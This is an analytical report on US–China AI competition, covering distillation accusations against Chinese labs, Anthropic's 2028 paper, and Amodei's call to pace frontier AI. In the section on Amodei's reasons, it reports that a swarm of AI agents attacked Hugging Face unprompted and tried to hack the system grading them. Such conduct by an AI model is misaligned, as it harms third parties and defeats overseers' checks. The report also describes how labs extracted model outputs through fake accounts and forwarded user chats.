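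The comparison with chip sanctions also doesn't work well. The chip shortage pushed Chinese engineers to do more with the chips they had, whereas a shortage of Claude would send Chinese laboratories more customers but take a good programming tool away from the people who build their models. So far, unofficial access has kept both effects small and prevented Anthropic from achieving much of what it wanted. If enforcement becomes strict enough to change that, Alibaba and Zhipu will gain users whose complaints help them improve their products, but their own engineers will have to rely on those products while they are still being improved.

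## Accusations of copying American models and Anthropic's paper on 2028

Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have used Claude to train competing models. In February 2026 it published figures for three of them. In May it published a paper about the world in 2028, in which it argued for a democratic lead in AI and asked the US government to help stop the copying. By September it was attributing more than 150 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba alone. The Chinese government replied that the accusation was false and also that distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, was normal.

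### How one model learns from another's answers

Suppose a laboratory wants its model to get better at repairing faulty software. It needs thousands of examples in which someone finds a fault, explains it and fixes it. If it paid programmers $50 per example, 10,000 examples would cost $500,000. It could instead give the same problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable, which cost $50 per million tokens of output in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). At 2,000 tokens an answer, that would cost $1,000. The laboratory then trains its own model to produce similar answers. It gets worked reasoning for far less than it would cost to produce from scratch, although it never sees Fable's parameters and its own model must already be fairly capable.

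A stronger model can also grade a weaker one's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against set criteria, producing scores that could then guide reinforcement learning.

Distillation is a problem for the argument for a democratic lead because export controls restrict chips but don't stop a laboratory from collecting another model's answers over the internet. A laboratory with few chips can therefore benefit from computing that someone else paid for. Anthropic concludes that fast Chinese progress does not prove the controls have failed, because much of that progress depends on copying. It adds that copying at scale takes advanced chips, and that distillation therefore strengthens the case for controls.

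That last point is only half convincing. Fewer chips would limit how much a laboratory could do with the answers it collected, but chip limits alone can't preserve a gap if copying works as well as Anthropic believes. The explanation also makes the controls harder to judge, because Anthropic can attribute any fast Chinese progress to copying unless someone measures how much copying contributed. Its February post does not include that measurement.

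### What OpenAI and Anthropic alleged

OpenAI began complaining about DeepSeek soon after the release of R1 in January 2025, at first privately. On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the US House committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to Taipei Times (2026). The News reported that OpenAI said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid the source of the requests, and that these employees had written code to collect outputs automatically.

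Anthropic published its own accusation 11 days later, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, it accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more, according to a report carried by Euronext. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave new figures in September. ThePrint reports the figures for Alibaba, and the Chinese finance site JRJ reports those for Moonshot and DeepSeek.

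| Date of accusation | Laboratory | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2026 | DeepSeek | no dates given | over 150,000 |
| 23 February 2026 | Moonshot | no dates given | over 3.4 million |
| 23 February 2026 | MiniMax | no dates given | over 13 million |
| 10 June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million |
| 10 September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
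| 10 September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| 10 September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding their totals would count the overlap twice. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have needed little more than four hours to match the total Anthropic had reported for it in February.

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, and Anthropic thinks it probably wanted them for training its own models to avoid such topics. If so, DeepSeek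 was using an American model to help train Chinese ones to censor, which is close to what Amodei fears.

Outsiders can't check these figures without Anthropic's records. One public hint came in January 2026, when users noticed that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. This is weak evidence of copying, because the web contains plenty of text written by Claude and a model can pick up the name there.

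### Replies that deny the copying

Chinese diplomats have mostly replied in general terms. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American AI technology. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the claims "entirely baseless", according to AFP's *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'* (2026). In July, Kratsios said that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable to make Kimi K3. Another spokesperson, Lin Jian, answered that China's AI came from self-reliance and a belief in sharing. As quoted in 北京青年报's *白宫官员指责月之暗面复制Anthropic模型 外交部回应* (2026), he objected to politicising technology but did not address Moonshot's conduct. In September, a third spokesperson, Mao Ning, again credited self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations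 and smears*.

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's memo, nor did Alibaba respond immediately to questions about Anthropic's letter. On 21 July, the day before Kratsios's accusation, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, denied rumours that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models. He attributed its performance to original design, including a new training method that he said got the effect of 40 trillion tokens of data from 20 trillion. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reports that even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked the release of K3, acknowledged that distillation could not explain its performance.

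Huang's denial doesn't rule out some copying, because a company can design its own model and still train it partly on Claude's answers. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges in Anthropic's February figure for Moonshot ran to 10,000 tokens, they would total 34 billion, less than 0.2% of the 20 trillion that Huang mentioned. But a laboratory can use such answers late in training, when a small amount of good material may change a model's behaviour a great deal.

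Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, answered Kratsios with a joke. He wrote that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, which was "Guinness World Record stuff". Shen (2026) quotes the post in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, and Chinese media enjoyed it too. Xian's reply is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable. But a laboratory can spend months building a model and add a competitor's outputs near the end, and Anthropic's February figures concerned earlier Claude models. Customers also had access to Fable before 1 July, since Anthropic had to suspend that access in June. According to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale, which Xian's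 joke doesn't address.

### Replies that defend it

In *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, published on 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce took up Xian's argument about dates. It said the American accusations had no factual or legal basis and applied a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), that the ministry rejected the accusation while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

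China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) went further on 9 September, a day after three American security agencies jointly warned about Chinese distillation. It called distillation a neutral method by which models "learn from one another" and said the practice helped developing countries share in AI. The ministry criticised unnamed American companies for "unfair terms" such as broad geographic restrictions, a description that fits Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-controlled companies. It offered talks and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms.

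The ministry denies only "industrial-scale" distillation, and its real defence is that distillation is normal. Later in the same statement, it complains of American threats over Chinese companies' "distillation activities" (蒸馏行为), which assumes there were some. It could have denied all distillation and still defended the practice without contradicting itself.

This objection has some merit. Anthropic itself calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) quotes this against the company. It also cites two well-known American academic models, Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, which researchers trained on data from OpenAI's GPT models or from people's conversations with them. It argues that Chinese companies "follow this same path" and are called thieves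 for it. It doesn't deny that they distill, but argues that distillation can't produce their advances in design and efficiency.

#### What copyright covers

The legal defence goes back to the first dispute over DeepSeek. In early 2025, Geopolitechs reported, a Chinese intellectual property lawyer told a WeChat group that copyright law doesn't really cover AI models. She thought it would be very hard to prove "substantial copying" if a laboratory trained only on another model's outputs and copied no parameters, source code or private training data. American commentators made a similar point about K3 in July 2026.

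Anthropic's own documents partly support the lawyer's argument. In February the company accused the laboratories of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions, and did not mention copyright. In May it asked Congress for a "legislative clarification that distillation attacks are illegal", which it would hardly need if existing law were clear. None of this excuses opening thousands of accounts under false pretences, and the lawyer does not argue that it does.

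#### Who else has copied

The Commerce Ministry's claim that Americans distill Chinese models is true in at least one case. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model. In a better-known case, Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, built its Composer 2 directly on Kimi K2.5 rather than distilling it, and admitted this only after developers found Kimi's name in the software's responses. Moonshot had published the model's parameters for anyone to download, whereas Anthropic keeps Claude's parameters secret, forbids using its outputs to train competing models and refuses Chinese customers. These cases undermine the idea that learning from a competitor's model is theft in itself, but they don't show that Americans did what Anthropic accuses the Chinese laboratories of doing.

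Fudan's other example is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. Elon Musk had already mocked Anthropic by asking how anyone dared steal what it had stolen from human programmers. The accusation of hypocrisy is fair, but the case helps the Chinese laboratories less than it seems to. A California court ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books could count as fair use, but let the claims over pirated copies go ahead. If courts treated distillation the same way, training on Claude's answers might be lawful and obtaining them through fake accounts unlawful.

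Chinese engineers also replied to OpenAI that copying made little difference. The engineer who wrote the rebuttal to Amodei argued that DeepSeek could have reached the level of R1-Zero without OpenAI's data by following the same path in reinforcement learning. That may be right, but it leaves open whether DeepSeek had access to the data. In the same WeChat groups, someone cited a study from the Chinese Academy of Sciences as finding high levels of distillation in most leading models. The exceptions were Google's Gemini and Claude, so the claim that everyone copies is better supported as a reply to OpenAI than as a reply to Anthropic.

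### A more damaging accusation in September

Anthropic alleged in September that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed their customers' conversations to Claude. By its account, people who thought they were talking to Kimi were reading Claude's answers, which Moonshot then kept for training. Moonshot allegedly did this through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Some of the conversations contained sensitive information.

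This gave Chinese users their own reason to be angry, and Chinese media reported it. JRJ relayed the figures without comment. 财新网's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) put the leak of Chinese users' data in its headline and the Commerce Ministry's denial just below. But the ministry had issued that denial on 9 September, in response to the American agencies. Anthropic published its report a day later, so the denial can't have answered the allegation about users' data.

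*中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* ("Chinese AI founders are politically foolish", 2026), which 虎嗅网 published from the WeChat account 野生编辑部, blames both sides. It argues that Anthropic uses the term "distillation attack" for three different things: breach of contract, fake accounts, and the forwarding of users' requests. The author thinks Anthropic wants American law to ban all training on a model's outputs, and says that one company shouldn't get to decide what distillation is.

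This is a good criticism. Anthropic's figures mix collected answers with forwarded conversations. People can reasonably disagree about training on another model's outputs and still agree that a company shouldn't deceive its customers.

The author is just as critical of the Chinese founders, arguing that they saw themselves as competing in a worldwide technical contest when their American competitors had already classed them as part of a national strategy. ByteDance had learned from its long fight over TikTok how Washington turns a business dispute into a security issue, and it avoided this mistake by forbidding distillation. The author still doesn't want other companies to stop distilling completely, because they would lose a way to catch up, but recommends keeping real users' data out of the process. This advice implies that the author doesn't believe the official denials.

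Other commentators focused more on Anthropic's motives. 钛媒体's June article *急眼的Anthropic炒作蒸馏，背后是叙事权之战* describes the distillation charge as hype from a rattled company and the dispute as a war over who controls the narrative. The site's September article *Anthropic之恶* ("The evil of Anthropic") argues that the company's "AI safety" looks more and more like a business.

### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, describes two possible futures that depend on what Washington does in 2026. In the one Anthropic wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. Chinese models do not match the best 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies win few customers outside "a narrow group of autocracies", and Washington has more leverage over Beijing on AI rules and trade.

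In the other future, Chinese laboratories are a few months behind, helped by distillation and American chips that they smuggle in or rent abroad. China makes up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster in its economy and army. Its hackers gain access to critical systems in most countries, and cheap Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries.

Anthropic asks for three kinds of policy:

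- **Chips:** stricter controls on chipmaking equipment, more money to stop smuggling, and an end to Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train models in Southeast Asia this way, which is legal because American law covers the sale of chips and not remote access to them.
- **Distillation:** penalties for laboratories that do it, a law making clear that it is illegal, and easier sharing of evidence between American companies and the government.
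- **Exports:** support for selling American AI abroad, so that Chinese systems don't become the standard there.

Anthropic calls the chip controls "incredibly successful", yet writes that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind", with American models estimated to be at least several months ahead. It attributes the narrow gap to smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation. It also cites estimates that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that tighter controls could give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic's explanation is possible, but if Chinese laboratories can stay this close with so little computing power, it may also matter less than Anthropic thinks. The paper doesn't show how much of their progress came from copying.

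The paper also differs from Amodei's earlier case on how to use a lead. He told ChinaTalk that America could use part of it to make its systems safe. Anthropic repeats that a close race discourages caution, and says that talks with China on safety will go best from a position of strength. But in its preferred future, nobody slows down. The lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI while American laboratories keep releasing much stronger models.

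#### The assurance to the Chinese people

Anthropic writes that it does "not seek to undermine the interests or ingenuity of the Chinese people", that it deeply respects them and China's AI community, and that its concern is with powerful authoritarian governments. This matches the motive Amodei has stated since 2025, but it is hard to accept as a description of the effects. In the future Anthropic prefers, Chinese people wait a year or more for the best AI, including whatever it can do for medicine, and Chinese companies lose most of their foreign customers. The paper doesn't repeat Amodei's suggestion that Chinese users might rent access to American models for peaceful work.

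Anthropic also says that the people in China who call export controls futile seem to be mainly officials and state media, who are probably trying to influence Washington, while executives at Chinese laboratories admit that the shortage of chips hurts them. The claim about executives is well supported. One called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". The claim about who calls controls futile is too simple, because someone can complain about a shortage of chips and also believe it won't last. The engineer argued in the 2025 rebuttal, which many people in the industry shared, that controls would cause delays but still fail in the end.

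### How China received the paper and Amodei's June essay

In its July and September statements, the Commerce Ministry does not mention the 2028 paper, but it rejects the paper's policies, especially penalties for distillation, and accuses Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power. Fudan's analysis appeared in English six days after the paper and discusses only Anthropic's February announcement, though it may be a translation of an earlier article. Duff's count of Chinese coverage does not include articles about the 2028 paper, so it provides no figure to compare with the more than 20 on "The Adolescence of Technology".

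Anthropic's 2028 paper was harder for a Chinese editor to use than "The Adolescence of Technology". Wallstreetcn could delete the paragraph on the Communist Party from "The Adolescence of Technology" and still have a long article about jobs, bioweapons and rogue machines. The 2028 paper is about competition with China from its opening lines, and almost nothing would be left if an editor cut that material.

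Amodei's "Policy on the AI Exponential", which came out in June, has five main parts, and only the last concerns geopolitics. In that part, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips, deny them to adversaries and defend one another against hostile AI. He would like the whole world to join eventually, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so the Chinese government could join only by changing how it rules.

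TMTPost included all of this in its full translation, but in the introduction it left out the coalition and objected to Amodei's plans for regulation, which would let the government block the release of a dangerous model.

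## Amodei's September 2026 call to slow AI and widen the American lead

For two years Amodei had argued that a lead over China would give American companies time to make AI safe, but he had not asked them to slow down. He did so in "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026. He also urged Washington to do more to hold China back, so that America could slow down and still be ahead. Chinese officials and state newspapers responded within two days, commenting mostly on China rather than the slowdown.

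### Why Amodei changed his mind

In January, Amodei called AI an existential risk but thought slowing it down was basically impossible, because autocracies would keep developing it if democracies held back. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, treats the September essay as a reversal of that view.

Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI. He writes that this has made progress "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, and that progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nobody had asked them to, and they also tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The damage was small, but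 Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that Anthropic has had similar, milder incidents.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause came too soon, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those behaviors directly, and he believes "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

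Others in the industry had already raised the alarm. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The statement does not name a rival country. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, reports that the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned in viral posts four days before Amodei's essay that AI was accelerating dangerously.

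Amodei proposes three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic commits to this whatever other companies do.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
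3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify them.

The steps need not come in strict order. Companies would keep training models but spend more time on safety and let outsiders confirm the results. Puel describes Anthropic's commitment as modest, but the first that a laboratory has made without waiting for others.

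### A slowdown no longer than the lead

According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei would let American companies slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because otherwise those projects might pull ahead. Amodei agrees with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He expects those projects to run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent. He argues that even if they took the lead and avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

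In the spring, the US government's CAISI estimated that the best Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind the leading American models. If that is the true lead and Chinese companies keep up their pace, American companies can delay their progress by a total of eight months before China catches up. Amodei wants a delay of a year or two, which is four to 16 months more than that lead allows. To make up the difference, he calls for both extending the American lead and getting China to slow down as well.

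To extend the American lead, Amodei wants Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, Stan reports. He also wants action against distillation and better protection against model theft. He believes that if the United States carries out these measures well, they will "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", which he calls the period when AI matters most geopolitically.

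Even a wider lead might not be enough, because a slowdown of a year or two could use up all of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for in its paper on 2028. Amodei accepts that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". On 13 September he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

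Bauschard accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A country with the best model might still be behind in factories, robots or trained engineers, and better test scores don't give it the capacity to build drones. This objection is useful because Amodei's whole timetable depends on measuring a single lead in months. Bauschard is less fair when he writes that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control and then assumes China's AI would obey the Chinese state. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says Chinese projects may lose control of their systems, or may keep control and use them for conquest.

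Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the slowdown, but Donald Trump did not. He said the next day that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins". He cited the American lead as a reason to keep going, although it was supposed to make a slowdown feasible.

### What the foreign ministry said

On 14 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the essay. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would serve nobody's interest and only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also called for open and inclusive development of AI for everyone's benefit.

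Guo's Chinese words were narrower than the English "fearmongering", which sounds like a dismissal of Amodei's warnings about AI. The state broadcaster's reporters, 朱 and 王 (2026), in *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程*, quote him as objecting to people who spread "all kinds of threat narratives" (各种威胁叙事). They report that he was answering a question about an American AI company's claim that China's AI development threatens the United States. He was probably rejecting the idea that China is dangerous, and his remarks leave open whether AI is.

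The English report from the state news agency Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), gives a different impression of what prompted him. It attributes the call for a slowdown to Amodei, Altman and Musk, and the warning about China to Amodei alone. A foreigner who read only this report could easily conclude that Beijing considered all three men alarmists about AI.

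The next day a Bloomberg reporter asked Guo to elaborate and to say how China assessed the risk that someone might use AI to make biological weapons. In *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026), the news site Guancha (观察者网) gave his answer a mild headline, reporting that China had "noted" the remarks of people in the American industry. This stock phrase commits a government to nothing and has none of the previous day's hostility.

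China's commerce ministry probably did not respond to Amodei's essay. Stan writes that the ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", but no other report of the official response mentions such a statement. The ministry had rejected American accusations about distillation on 9 September, three days before Amodei published the essay (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). Stan, who found the quotation in Global Times, most likely mistook a remark about American policy for a reply to Amodei.

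### "Cold War playbook"

Global Times published its first attack on 13 September, and foreign news agencies treated it as an editorial. Beijing Daily (北京日报), the newspaper of the capital's party committee, republished the Chinese text that afternoon as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), or "Taking aim at Chinese AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script".

The editorial likens Amodei's proposal to a campaign against *neijuan* (内卷), the self-defeating competition among companies that China's government has been trying to curb. It then argues that the proposal looks reasonable but conceals a plan to contain China. It says Amodei would first "choke" China to widen the gap, then negotiate with it, on conditions, about slowing down together. The measures it lists are banning sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, fighting distillation, and protecting model weights from theft and hacking.

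Much of this is accurate. Amodei does want to widen the gap and hold talks. The third measure is an odd thing to resent, since a company that protects its property from hackers deprives no one of anything they have a right to. The claim that Amodei wants to shut China out of global AI governance is wrong, because his third step is for democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. The label "tech right" also fits Musk much better than Amodei, who has supported AI regulation and publicly attacked the Trump administration's chip sales.

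The editorial concedes more than its headline suggests. It accepts that rapid AI development has brought safety risks and a danger of losing control, and calls these problems for all humanity. It then uses this point against Amodei, arguing that cutting China out of the world's AI industry would make mistakes more damaging and loss of control more likely, which would defeat the purpose of "pacing". Amodei has some reason to take this argument seriously. If Chinese laboratories are as careless as he expects, everyone is safer when they can learn from American safety work, and in 2025 he had hoped that DeepSeek would do so. But sharing safety methods doesn't require selling chips, though the editorial treats the two as inseparable.

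#### What the news article left out

On 14 September People's Daily Online carried another, longer Global Times report, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The reporters found that Amodei "mentioned China 12 times", which they present as a sign of his preoccupation. They don't explain whether they counted "Chinese" as well. The essay's introduction and the outline of its three steps refer only to "authoritarian powers" and "authoritarian governments", so all the mentions of China by name come later. Twelve would not be many for an essay whose annotated French translation takes about half an hour to read. But the count is a poor measure of how much the essay concerns China, because a single sentence about widening America's lead matters more to Beijing than ten passing references.

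The reporters also shortened an important quotation. Amodei called China "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities", but Global Times quotes him as saying that China has "by far the most advanced AI capabilities". The cut removes an insult to China's political system, but it also makes Amodei seem to rank China first in the world, when he ranked it first among autocracies. That contradicts the article's previous sentence, which quotes him as wanting to widen America's lead.

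The largest omission is in the article's opening summary, which covers the danger of a Chinese lead and the measures against China, then mentions "global pacing" without having explained that Amodei wants American companies to slow down, or why. This is the subject of the essay. Eight months earlier, Wallstreetcn had translated "The Adolescence of Technology" with the dangers of AI intact but without the accusation against the party. Global Times did roughly the opposite, and readers of either outlet would have struggled to see how Amodei connects the dangers of AI with his concerns about China.

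Other Chinese coverage was fuller. On 15 September The Paper (澎湃新闻), also state media, published *三巨头齐踩刹车，AI扩张会减速吗* ("Three giants hit the brakes together, will AI's expansion slow?") (2026). It opens with the incidents of misbehaving agents and the former Anthropic employee's warning of doomsday, and treats the slowdown as a story about American laboratories. State ownership evidently did not require every outlet to cover the essay as an attack on China.

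### Can Washington restrict China and ask for its help?

Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by admitting that pacing AI worldwide would eventually need China's cooperation while asking for limits on chips, computing power and models to slow China down. Lizzi C. Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute in the United States, raised the same problem with the Associated Press, asking "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if Washington wants China's help with safety while denying it the computing power to build the best models.

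Amodei's answer goes back to 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that export controls and worry about a race "aren't really opposed". He thinks a lead gives America time for safety work and something to bargain with. Anthropic has likewise argued that a large lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety.

This answer is logically sound. Rival governments often restrict each other and negotiate at the same time. During the Cold War, the United States kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union while the two countries agreed on limits to nuclear weapons, so a "Cold War playbook" would include treaties. Amodei also has reason to want both, because restrictions and agreements are two ways of gaining the same year or two. If one fails, he would need more of the other.

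Beijing has much less reason to want this combination. Suppose China is eight months behind and both countries agree to slow down by a year. The slowdown itself would leave China eight months behind, and the chip controls would widen the gap in the meantime. China would gain some protection from runaway AI, which matters a great deal if Amodei is right about the danger. But it would also be agreeing to stay second in a technology that he says will decide who dominates whom.

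Washington could improve the offer by promising to relax the controls in return for a slowdown it could verify, and the controls give it bargaining power only if it is willing to relax them. Amodei's 2024 plan offered a bargain of this kind, but he now wants the lead to grow over the three to five years he considers most important. America can't easily trade the controls away during those years without giving up the lead they were meant to produce.

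Amodei fears that a swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months. Refusing to sell China chips this autumn would do little to lengthen America's lead by then, because it would mostly affect models China trains later. In the meantime, he depends on the existing lead and on whatever China agrees to do.

A large lead may also make China more dangerous. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. They could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that their time to act was running out. Amodei could reply that Washington would see an overwhelming Chinese lead the same way, but this only shows that the problem is hard for both sides.

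One argument would allow a longer slowdown without any agreement. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that slowing American companies would also slow China, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Anthropic can hardly dismiss this, since it attributes much of China's progress to distillation. If Anthropic is right, an eight-month pause would shorten the American lead by less than eight months. But if Washington stopped distillation through the measures Amodei wants, Chinese laboratories would depend less on American models. The lead would be safer from copying, but a pause would then reduce it by more.

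#### The effect of the language

Amodei's proposal could fail because of how it sounds, even if it is consistent. Sun Chenghao, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua University, said that AI safety becomes hard to discuss once people read it geopolitically. Amodei's essay is easy to read that way because he argues in it for both slowing down and restricting China. He also told CBS News, in an interview that Shultz quotes, that he had "a hawkish position on China".

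*Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in Singapore's The Straits Times, argues that Amodei's language may also make the West less willing to cooperate with China. The writer, a freelance policy adviser, thinks it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called it authoritarian and a grave danger. He or she cites a study which found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public more reluctant to cooperate with them against common threats, but admits that the study was about the public and that political leaders make the decisions.

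In July, AI industry employees had asked for a slowdown without mentioning China's government. If Amodei had done the same, he would have had no answer for Americans, including the president, who say that China would overtake the United States. He included the passages about China's government largely to make the essay acceptable in Washington, though they also make it hard for Beijing to accept.

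### Did Amodei have a commercial motive?

Global Times put the accusation that Amodei had commercial motives in its headline, and two experts in the article explained those motives differently. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said that technology companies gain in the short term by making AI seem "more powerful, mysterious, and even dangerous" than it is. Liu argued that if the public believes AI will decide the fate of nations, an AI company stops looking like an ordinary business, so governments give it more attention, newcomers find it harder to compete, and investors value it more highly. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models, which were challenging it on cost and performance.

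Americans made similar accusations, and Global Times quoted them at length. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. The article also attributes to The Atlantic the view that the essay was posturing, although the magazine was describing what sceptics would think.

The circumstances give the charge some weight. In September Anthropic was preparing to go public, and the Associated Press expected the sale to value it at many hundreds of billions of dollars. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the company had just made a profit for two quarters in a row and was beating OpenAI. A company in front has the least to lose if everyone agrees to slow down. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Restrictions on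 chips and distillation would also weaken the Chinese companies that offer cheaper models.

Karpf is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine. He objects that an industry should not regulate itself, whatever its leaders believe, which is a more useful argument than guessing at motives. The objection is strongest against the second step, in which companies would agree among themselves how fast to go. The first step partly addresses it, because outside evaluators would be inside Anthropic and could report what they found, though Karpf might reasonably ask who chooses them.

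Two facts fit the commercial explanation poorly. Anthropic gave up revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars when it stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies in 2025. That loss was small beside a share sale of this size, so it shows little more than that the company had concerns besides money. The support of Altman and Musk is harder to explain this way. If a slowdown mainly protected the leading company, its competitors should have been the first to object. They might still welcome weaker Chinese rivals, but they could have asked for chip controls without agreeing to slow down.

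The dispute over open-weight models is less clear. In *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*, Chen (2026) reports that Amodei denied in July that Anthropic had lobbied to ban these models. None of his three steps amounts to a ban. But most of the leading open-weight models come from China, and companies can't train new ones without chips, so the controls could have much of the effect of a ban. Xiao is right about who would benefit, even if Amodei's denial is honest.

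Liu's argument has a different weakness. He explains why a company might exaggerate the danger of AI, but that isn't evidence that the danger is exaggerated. The agents' attack on Hugging Face did happen, and to a competitor's system. Global Times' own editorial had acknowledged the danger of losing control a day earlier. Liu himself told the newspaper that long-term risks deserve serious attention, but it gave this remark only half a sentence, near the end of a long section on Anthropic's interests.

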